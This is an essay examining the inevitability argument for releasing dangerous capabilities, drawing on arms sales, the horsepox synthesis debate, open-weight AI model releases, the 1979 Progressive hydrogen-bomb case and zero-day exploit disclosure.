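# "It would have happened anyway": technological inevitability and the responsibility of those who release a dangerous capability

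## What the argument says and what responsibility means here

The inevitability argument is a defence for people who release a dangerous capability, such as an exploit (code that attacks a flaw in software), a weapon design, a result in biology or an AI model. According to this argument, the capability would have become available anyway, so the people who released it changed nothing and don't deserve blame for what others do with it.

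Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, gave a short version of the argument on 25 July 2002. He said Britain could shut its defence industry, and the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short essay against this reasoning, quotes the remark and credits it to *The Mirror*.

A newer use of the argument comes from the dispute over open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter supporting such models in July 2026. A month later, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a commentator who calls himself neutral, summed up the supporters' case as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". On this view, bad people will get the models regardless, and good people can use them for defence. The companies'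 wording is more cautious. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, also posted in July, claims only that closed weights will not stop a determined attacker from going after powerful AI.

Neither Blair nor the companies spelled the whole argument out. Blair made a prediction about rival suppliers and left his listeners to draw the moral. In full, the argument has four steps:

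1. Once people know that a technology is possible, nobody can contain it.
2. So others will soon make the capability available, whatever this releaser does.
3. So this release makes no difference to the harm.
4. Whoever makes no difference to a harm bears no responsibility for it.

Steps 3 and 4 together imply that the releaser bears no responsibility for the harm that follows. Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the world, which evidence about technology and rivals can support or undermine. Step 4 is a moral principle, which such evidence cannot establish. A critic can therefore accept every prediction and still reject the conclusion, roughly as the essay in Butterflies and Wheels does with Blair.

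The argument can also skip step 1. Blair could do so because other countries already had arms industries, and he only had to suppose that they would take the orders. People who defend the release of something new usually need step 1.

### What counts as a release

Releasing a capability means making it available to people whom the releaser neither chooses nor supervises. A security researcher who discovers a way to break into a popular program has learned something, but she has not yet equipped anyone else to do it. If she writes working attack code and keeps it on her own machine, she has built the capability in private. If she lets a client run the code through her server, where she sees every use and can cut the client off, she is providing supervised access. She releases the capability only when she posts the code on a public page.

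AI developers have more options than she does. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted them into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, open to queries through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman treats all six as ways of releasing a system. The narrower sense of release that matters for the inevitability argument covers only the last two, because a developer can track and restrict what people do through an interface but mostly cannot track what they do with a copy.

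Some cases are borderline. A developer may offer the download only to approved researchers, so that it chooses the recipients but can't supervise them. Solaiman considers this restriction unreliable because researchers can pass the files on to people who weren't approved. Files can also leak. By Solaiman's account, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering access to a hosted version. A leak is still a release, but the leaker is the one who made it, and the developer should be judged on how well it guarded the files.

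An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that encode what it learned in training. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, with or without the training code and data, so that anyone can run the model on their own hardware and change it. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can only send it requests.

Two cases from 2026 show how much supervision a developer gives up by releasing a model for download. In September, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could help with developing biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could find the misuse partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. By contrast,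 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 model available for public download on 27 July, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*. Moonshot cannot monitor copies on other people's computers in the same way, and anyone who has a copy can try to remove its safeguards without interference.

A release is also permanent, or close to it, and both camps in the open-weights dispute agree on this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), NVIDIA's July letter, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in a reply that nobody can withdraw weights once they are out.

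Everything in steps 2 and 3 depends on a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if this releaser had not released the capability. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and it includes who else would have released the capability, when, and to whom. People tend to reduce it to whether the capability would eventually have come out. For example, saying that someone else would have sold arms if Britain had stopped doesn't establish that another country would have sold the same weapons to the same buyers that year.

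### Four senses of responsibility

Researchers in natural language processing are split about evenly on whether professionals should bear ethical responsibility for the misuse of a system that is already public, according to Solaiman. Some of that disagreement is probably real, but some may arise because "responsibility" has at least four senses that matter for a release.

In the weakest sense, being responsible for a harm means causing it. If a gardener gives his neighbour a cutting that carries a blight nobody could have detected, and the neighbour's crop dies, the gardener caused the loss, but it would be odd to blame him for it.

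Being blameworthy means deserving moral criticism for an act or its outcome. A drunk driver who gets home without injuring anyone is still blameworthy.

Being liable means owing compensation or facing a penalty, and someone can be liable without being to blame. In many countries, for example, the law makes an employer pay for damage that a careless employee causes on the job, even if the employer chose and trained the employee well.

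Responsibility also includes duties that arise after release. If a software company takes every reasonable care before shipping a program and later learns of a dangerous flaw, it ought to warn its users and fix the flaw, whether or not anyone can fault it for the original mistake.

A person can bear some of these four kinds of responsibility for a release without bearing the others. Suppose a biologist publishes a result whose danger no reasonable person could have foreseen, and years later someone uses it in an attack. She contributed to the attack but deserves no blame, and a court might well find that she owes nothing. Yet if she knows more than anyone else about the method, it seems clear that she should help with the countermeasures. Duties after release are a particular problem for open-weight developers because they cannot recall their models, which is the most obvious remedy for a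 faulty product.

Step 4 therefore has four versions, and a person can hold one without the others. A company might deny all blame for an attack that was bound to happen and still accept that it should help the victims.

### Justification and excuse

A justification is a reason that makes an act permissible. An excuse removes or reduces blame for an act that remains wrong. A firefighter who breaks down a stranger's door to reach a child has a justification, because breaking the door was the right thing to do. A man with a high fever who breaks down the same door, convinced that it is his own, has an excuse. He should have left the door alone, but it would be unfair to blame him much.

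Butterflies and Wheels makes the same distinction with a grimmer case, that of people who took part in atrocities because they would have been punished or killed for refusing. It argues that this threat softens our judgement of them but does nothing to make what they did right.

People use "it was inevitable" in both ways. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, gives an example of the justification. Someone is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory and knows that another applicant will take it if he refuses. Glover defends the view that only consequences matter to whether an act is right. On that view, if taking the job would make no difference, then taking it is not wrong, and someone who takes it for that reason has nothing to apologise for. Glover adds that acts which seem to make no difference often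 do, through side effects that are easy to overlook.

The excuse sounds similar. A chemist who publishes a method for making a toxin, and then sees a poisoner use it, might admit that she should have kept it to herself. She might still ask people to judge her less harshly because a rival laboratory was a month away from publishing the same method, so the poisoner would soon have had it anyway.

The difference between a justification and an excuse matters because an excuse admits that the act was wrong. If the chemist offers an excuse, she cannot consistently plan to publish the next toxin on the same grounds. Blair was defending an industry that he intended to keep, and an AI company deciding whether to publish its next model is in the same position. Both need a justification, because an excuse would earn them only some leniency afterwards.

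### What each step needs

Step 1 is true only if merely knowing that a technology is possible is enough to defeat any attempt to contain it. This is easily confused with the more modest claim that a technology cannot be contained once it has been released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, makes the modest claim when it describes such models as impossible to contain. In July 2026, after several strong Chinese models had come out and more American companies had turned to openness, US Senator Mark Warner told reporters that he was "not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle", as The Straits Times reports. He too was talking about technology that had already been released.

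For capabilities that have not yet been released, Step 1 requires that nobody controls a scarce ingredient, such as a material, a rare skill or a machine, or that such control always fails. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this is true. Anthropic's Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

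Step 2 requires that a rival would, not just could, make the capability available soon and to the same people. People often overlook the last condition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a note on Amodei's proposals, warns that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from "sophisticated actors". NVIDIA writes of determined attackers. Both may be right about skilled and persistent people. But a release also reaches clumsy or impulsive people, and step 2 is true only if they too would soon have got the capability from someone else.

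Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and reports that the gap has held for several years. If that is right, a leading company that published its best weights today would make that level of capability publicly available about six months earlier than it would otherwise have been. Whether six months is negligible depends on what attackers and defenders could do in that time.

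The words "whatever this releaser does" also require the rivals' plans to be independent of the release. If a rival publishes because this releaser did, or builds on the release, the releaser helped create the supply that was supposed to make the release irrelevant.

Step 3 holds only if the harm is the same with or without the release, so even a small difference makes it false. Glover warns of what he calls a size illusion. In his example, as Pomona College relates it, a donor correctly thinks that her gift will make no significant difference to a famine, then concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone, which is false if the gift saves a life. A releaser can make the same mistake, because one extra victim, or an attack that comes in March instead of September, barely changes the yearly figures for attacks.

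Step 4 needs a general principle that ties responsibility, in whichever of the four senses is at issue, to making a difference. Glover's view of consequences supplies one for whether an act is wrong, but someone who holds that view still has to add something about blame, liability and duties afterwards.

The principle is general, so it also applies outside laboratories and AI companies. Butterflies and Wheels describes some young men who come across an old man on his own. One of them is set on having him robbed and can't be talked out of it, but a companion does the robbing instead. The robbery would have happened whether or not the companion did it. Anyone who relies on step 4 must either call the companion blameless or explain how a releaser differs from him. One obvious candidate is that the companion robs the old man himself, whereas a releaser hands over something that another person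 chooses to use for harm.

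## Can a technology known to be possible be contained?

Steps 1 and 2 of the inevitability argument are predictions that nobody can contain a technology once people know it is possible, and that others will therefore soon make it available whatever the releaser does. Scholars have defended versions of both for about a century, usually without a particular release in mind, and with better arguments than slogans like "It would have happened anyway."

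### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the most careful version of the inevitability claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Bostrom's reasoning doesn't require anyone to pursue each capability on purpose. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, a country that refused to fund face recognition would still have bought faster chips, better cameras and better general-purpose software, until a student could build a working system in a weekend. Withholding funds from one line of research may therefore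 fail to contain a technology.

The conjecture could still be false. Bostrom mentions that a capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or that people might never develop it even though research continues. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and research could stop before a capability is developed.

For someone releasing a capability, though, the main problem with the conjecture is that it includes no dates. Bostrom observes that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. Someone who publishes a capability today needs a prediction about the near future, because step 2 is about what others would soon have done. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean people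 will use it in a particular way, or at all.

An older tradition, technological determinism, treats technology as a force that develops by its own logic while society adapts to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern people adopt the most efficient method almost automatically, so that technique has escaped their control. The American economist Robert Heilbroner took a more moderate view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), arguing that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order because each one depends on earlier knowledge and skills. But he thought determinism mainly described a period in which societies had let technical change loose and had barely begun to build institutions to guide it. Evidence from such a period can't establish that attempts to guide technology would fail.

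In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner called determinism too sweeping because it overlooks the real choices people have as a technology takes shape. He thought it more accurate to say that people sleepwalk through these changes. If he is right, the long list of uncontained technologies includes many that nobody tried to contain.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require a strong form of determinism. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or never.

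The historical evidence that individual inventors are replaceable comes mostly from multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other people dropped their own work when they saw the result in print.

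Merton's point is a serious challenge to the claim that holding back would have made a difference, since it suggests that rivals are often at work unseen. But the time between a discovery and its rediscovery varies widely. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and botanists arrived at them again around 1900. Someone who cites multiple discovery to defend a release may therefore be right that others would have made the same discovery but wrong by a generation about when. Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out inventions that people considered but did not pursue, and almost none of the discoverers on them faced anyone trying to stop them.

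### What a proof of possibility gives away

Step 1 begins with people knowing that a technology is possible. Simple arithmetic shows why that knowledge is valuable to rivals.

Suppose a laboratory is considering a project that would cost $10 million and be worth $30 million if it succeeded. Its scientists think there is a 25% chance that the project is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that they are good enough to do it. The expected return is 0.25 × 0.6 × $30 million, or $4.5 million, so they turn the project down. Then someone elsewhere demonstrates that it works. The laboratory's scientists have learned no new technique and are no more skilled, so their chance of doing it if it is possible is still 60%, but they now know that it is possible. The expected return rises to 0.6 × $30 million, or $18 million, which makes the project worth starting.

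Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) lists ways true information can do harm. One is that merely demonstrating an achievement, such as the nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it. Bostrom distinguishes the hazard of specific data, such as a blueprint, from the hazard of a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. A demonstration can also narrow the search, since a team with four candidate approaches can drop three once it learns which one succeeded.

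Sometimes a sign of interest in a technology is enough to prompt others to pursue it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as evidence that the weapons were useful and began its own programme.

This partly supports step 1, because it explains why a proven technology attracts imitators. But the person who first demonstrates the technology can't count those imitators as independent rivals, and before her demonstration people did not know it was possible.

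The main question in a dispute about the horsepox virus was how much a demonstration adds. On 19 January 2018, the virologists Ryan Noyce and David Evans and a colleague published an account of how they had made the virus from synthetic DNA. They wanted a better vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The world had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold variola. That October, the journal *PLOS Pathogens* ran opposing essays on whether anyone should have published the work. Coyne (2018), who edited the essays, explains in *Horsepox* that critics feared others could apply the same approach to smallpox.

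Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, gave a version of the inevitability argument. They wrote that the world is full of talented scientists who don't need a blueprint, because earlier publications already contained the knowledge. They also claimed that "all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over centuries". They therefore thought governments should regulate the products and educate people about the risks. The cost of gene synthesis had dropped about 250-fold in ten years, which helped their case.

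The same essay gives two reasons to doubt the sweeping claim. Noyce and Evans stressed that the work remained hard and required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They also wrote approvingly of the laws that make it a crime to possess variola. If every attempt to contain a technology fails, it is unclear why those laws would succeed. Perhaps they meant that governments can contain materials but not knowledge. That position is sensible but much weaker than step 1, because keeping a weapon's materials out of reach is enough to protect its potential victims.

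Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that the horsepox synthesis paper made the work easier for others by reducing their uncertainty and recording how the team had overcome difficulties. He quoted a synthetic biologist and adviser to the World Health Organization who said he would not have known how to do some of what the paper described. Inglesby admitted that other virologists saw no great advance in it. He objected most strongly to one stated benefit, showing that the synthesis was possible. On that reasoning, he pointed out, a scientist could create a new pandemic risk to show that the risk exists. He also doubted that the vaccine research had required the synthesis, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a horsepox strain and would have shared it.

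Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, conceded more to Noyce and Evans than Inglesby did. He wrote that anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew that viruses of this size could be built, since others had assembled far larger genomes. But in his view, most people would not have made the connection until news stories about horsepox spelled it out, so "they could have worked it out" was true only of a few specialists.

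Esvelt's view seems the most persuasive of the three, and Lewis and colleagues give the general rule behind it. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they probably know an easy discovery already or will soon make it. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery can be dangerous, because many of them would never have made it on their own. Esvelt also proposed strengthening one barrier by having companies screen every order of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, which would restrict a material that most laboratories can't make for themselves.

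### Technologies that people left alone

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke, and more than sixty years later nine do. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and reports that they abandoned most of them. Physicists everywhere have known since 1945 that the bomb works. States stopped for reasons that included treaties, pressure from allies and the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium. Control was far from complete, since six more countries have built the bomb since Kennedy spoke, though one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he warned might have them by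 the 1970s.

Human cloning is another, weaker case of containment. Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Many countries forbid the attempt, but hardly anyone has a strong reason to try, so the bans have not been tested much.

One scientist was enough to break the norm against creating gene-edited babies, but the procedure did not become widely available, and the norm has largely held since. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, a change they could pass on to their own children. A third edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Over the next seven years nobody announced a credible repeat, although by 2025 some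 American start-ups were raising money for research toward one.

Biologists have tried to act earlier with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such organisms, argued in *Science* that researchers should not create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Scientists discussed the question further at conferences in 2025, including one in Paris. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so it's too early to call this a success, but restraint should be easiest before anyone has shown that it can be done.

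Maas's catalogue covers much more than weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Some of the delays had nothing to do with danger. English investors, for example, neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

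Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that got built and mostly forget the ones that were abandoned. When they do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. This explains much of the confidence behind step 1. But many of his cases came down to cost, bureaucratic rivalry or doubts about whether the technology would work, so they provide little evidence about whether governments could stop one that everybody wants.

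The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to find the harder cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because it would have harmed others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the results for the three cases the group has investigated.

| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone, as AI Impacts estimates it | Period | What held it back |
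|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering against global warming | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Since 1974, with a scientific taboo until 2006 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | From 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
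| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Since 1974 | Boards take the blame for harm and get little credit for benefits |

These sums are far larger than the profit on most dangerous products, so if the estimates are roughly right, money alone does not make a technology unstoppable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also describes how restraint can reinforce itself. Engineers normally learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it. Once the United States and other countries made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn, costs stayed high and fewer customers wanted the plants.

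The main weakness of this evidence, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the benefits would have gone to society at large. It isn't clear that any one company or government could have captured them, so those that held back may have had little to gain by going ahead. Such restraint can also end suddenly. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Secrecy is another problem. AI Impacts gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example of a government doing what others considered unethical because it thought it could get away with it.

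Italy's refusal of nuclear power did not stop France from using it. When one country holds back, the technology remains available elsewhere, as anyone who says "others will do it" expects. National restraint is relevant to a release only when the item is hard to move across borders, like a reactor and unlike a computer file.

### Whether the customers go elsewhere

Arms sales are the oldest setting for the argument, and they test step 2 directly because governments sometimes refuse to sell and researchers can look at what the buyer did next. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) examines two buyers that the United States cut off, Turkey and Pakistan.

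A country that changes arms suppliers has to retrain its forces, find new spare parts and make the new weapons work with the old ones. It may also lose maintenance support for equipment it already has. These problems are small for rifles, which factories all over the world produce, and very large for fighter aircraft, which few countries can make.

Turkey bought a Russian air defence system despite American objections, and the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey then pressed Washington for more F-16s, of which it is the largest foreign operator, rather than turning to Russian jets. It also refrained from activating the Russian air defence system. When Turkey couldn't buy from the United States, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members, which often coordinated their own restrictions.

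Pakistan fits the slogan better. It bought weapons from China throughout, and its purchases peaked when the United States suspended sales. During the Cold War, China supplied mostly small arms and less advanced equipment, which were a real but inferior substitute for American weapons. That has changed as Chinese weapons have improved, and the two countries now produce a fighter together, though Pakistan still values its American F-16s.

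These two cases show that Blair's prediction needs checking for each weapon and each buyer. They can't settle how buyers behave in general, and the Stimson Center itself calls for quantitative studies. Another supplier may step in, but later, at a higher price and with a worse product. The Turkish case is also awkward for opponents of arms sales, because it shows that a refusal that works for ten years can help create a supplier that makes the next refusal pointless. The American embargo of 1975 to 1978 spurred Turkey to build its own arms industry, and over the following decades Turkey cut the share of equipment it buys abroad from 70% to 30%.

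### What governments and developers can still control in AI

For AI models, the equivalent of the rival supplier is the next company to publish weights of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed models on its combined index of tests. A year earlier, it had found gaps of five to 22 months, depending on the test. Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 figure of about six months falls within that earlier range.

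The gap can be much smaller on a single skill. According to The Wire China, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available to customers only since June, on a widely watched ranking for one kind of programming. But such a ranking measures one thing that users like, and a model can lead it while trailing badly at the tasks that would matter to an attacker. Anyone who relies on the lag to excuse a release should use a figure for the dangerous capability in question.

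The lag also depends on what followers can get from leaders. Training a powerful model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which the United States has tried to keep from Chinese companies. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours these controls, claims that they delay and degrade China's ability to train leading models when they target the right chokepoints. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek, one of those companies, still released a highly competitive open-weight model by relying on better memory management and synthetic data. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that controls may delay followers but no longer determine who leads.

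The three disagree less than they seem to, since none denies that scarce chips slow a company down or claims that scarcity has kept China out of the field. For step 1, this means chip controls don't contain AI the way controls on uranium and plutonium have helped contain the bomb. But chip controls do add months of delay, which is what matters for step 2.

Followers can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the American official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying capabilities this way through a platform designed to evade detection, and of relying on export-controlled Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that sanctions were possible. These are claims by one side in a trade conflict.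 If they are true, American controls had serious gaps, which supports pessimism about containment. But Moonshot would also have needed American chips and models to get where it did, so its success would not be evidence that it would have got there by the same date without them.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can try to detect distillation and close the accounts involved. It can also withdraw the model altogether. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, which ended foreign access at once. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the order could not have cut off access to copies people had already downloaded.

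After publication, the only scarce input left is the hardware to run the model, which can be a real obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. A teenager can't run it on a laptop, but he can rent the hardware by the hour unless the company that owns it checks what he is doing. Smaller models, which need less hardware, also keep getting better.

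### From someone to anyone

A technology can be built without becoming usable by everyone, as has been the case with nuclear weapons since 1945. As Lewis and colleagues note, even perfect knowledge of how to make a nuclear weapon would be useful only to something like a large state, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Most capabilities lie somewhere between the two, and control has usually achieved only delay. That delay has lasted for decades where builders needed rare materials, and for months where they needed chips and good engineers. The value of either delay depends on what people do with the time.

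Open-weight AI is unusual because a company that has trained a model can equip anyone who has suitable hardware by uploading a file, whereas a state that tests a bomb does not arm its neighbours by doing so. A developer who says that the public would soon have had the capability anyway is therefore mostly predicting that another company will choose to upload a similar file. Few companies can train such models, and governments can influence them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, and The Wire China suggests that Beijing may now need to set limits on it. The developer's prediction is a good one as long as several capable companies are committed to publishing, but it would become a poor one if they or their governments changed their minds.

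## What a release changes when the technology was coming anyway

Even if a developer is right that another company will soon publish an equally capable model, the developer's own release can add to the harm, which would make step 3 of the inevitability argument false. The release makes the capability available sooner, and it may reach more people, including some with little skill or money. The developer also decides which safeguards come with the capability and whether anyone can notice misuse or withdraw the capability.

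### Counting the added harm

The harm that a release adds is a difference between two quantities, measured over a stated period:

added harm = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

To get an expected harm, multiply the harm in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results.

In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to publish a model and counts harm over the next five years. Misuse of a public model this capable does 100 units of harm a year. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish an equally capable model after six months and a 20% chance that nobody will. Once one such model is public, a second adds no further harm.

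If the company publishes, the expected harm is 5 × 100, or 500 units. If it doesn't publish, there is an 80% chance of four and a half years of misuse (450 units) and a 20% chance of none, so the expected harm is 360 units. The release therefore adds 140 units. The same answer comes from taking the two possibilities separately:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 500 = 40 + 100 = 140

The inevitability argument implies that the answer is 0. A critic who ignores rivals and counts all misuse of the company's model would say 500.

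Of the 140 units, 100 come from the one-in-five chance that the prediction about the rival is wrong, and only 40 come from the six months' head start. A company in this position should therefore worry more about whether the rival will publish at all than about whether it is six or eight months behind. If the company were 95% sure that the rival would publish, the total would fall to 72.5 units. If it were certain, the release would still add 50, because people would have six more months to misuse the model. The release would add nothing only if the rival were certain to publish an equal model on the same day.

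The result also depends on the period chosen. Over ten years, the head start would still account for 40 units, but the other part would double to 200. Ten years is probably too long for an AI model, since people who want to misuse one will have moved on to something better by then. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of a release, including those to defenders, and assumes that the company's decision doesn't affect the rival's.

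### Bringing the date forward

In 1979, the US government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In a defence that resembled the inevitability argument, the magazine claimed that any diligent person could find the material in public sources, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. The judge had to decide whether making the information available sooner was a harm in itself.

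In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that some of the material was public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not, and that picking out and combining the relevant facts took expertise. He thought nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it required heavy industry and a team of able scientists. However, he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

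Warren gave an example of how long experts can pursue a mistaken approach. In the late 1930s, French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction did not fully account for how neutrons from one fission could set off further fissions over many steps. The idea seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test, which was odd if the information was as easy to get as the magazine claimed.

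He then granted the magazine's main premise, that it might well be "only a question of time" before other countries had the bomb, but he wrote that time is sometimes very important. He mentioned Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which arrived too late to have much effect on the outcome of the Second World War.

Warren's reasoning is a good answer to step 3, but he never estimated how much time the article would save. The expert witnesses disagreed, and he found only that publication "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. He relied instead on what he called the disparity of risk, meaning that people can later undo mistaken censorship but not a nuclear war. That disparity matters, but without an estimate of the probability, a judge could use it to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons.

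The courts kept the article out of print for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that set out much of the same material. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. Hansen's letter fits the magazine's argument that someone else would publish, but he wrote it in reaction to the case, so it was hardly an independent release. India claimed a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017. If the article sped up either country's work, the effect is hard to detect after so many years.

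### From a few attackers to many

Criminals can sometimes already exploit a software flaw when someone makes it public. In a zero-day attack, the attacker exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so users have no patch to install.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a way to look for such attacks after the fact, using records from the security company Symantec. One set listed the malicious files its antivirus software had detected. Another listed every program that consenting customers had downloaded, on 11 million computers, whether or not anyone yet knew it was harmful. The researchers took files that exploited a known flaw and searched the download records for earlier copies. If a copy turned up from before the flaw's disclosure, somebody had been secretly using the flaw to attack people.

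They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. The secret attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and those on 15 of the flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

Some attackers could already exploit each of the 18 flaws before its disclosure. Most of them seem to have chosen their targets carefully and kept what they knew to themselves. Disclosure let many other criminals use the flaws. This is good evidence against the assumption that a capability can do no further damage once some attackers have it.

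The jump in attacks after disclosure is weaker evidence of how much damage a disclosure adds. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so part of the jump may come from the change in what they counted. Comparing before and after also doesn't show what would have happened without disclosure. Some of these flaws would probably have spread among criminals anyway, and some attackers act sooner because they expect a disclosure. In 2011, the people who attacked the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. Disclosure also prompts software companies to write patches, and these figures don't include the attacks that patches prevent.

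Attackers have since become faster. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, estimated that the average time between a patch and the exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

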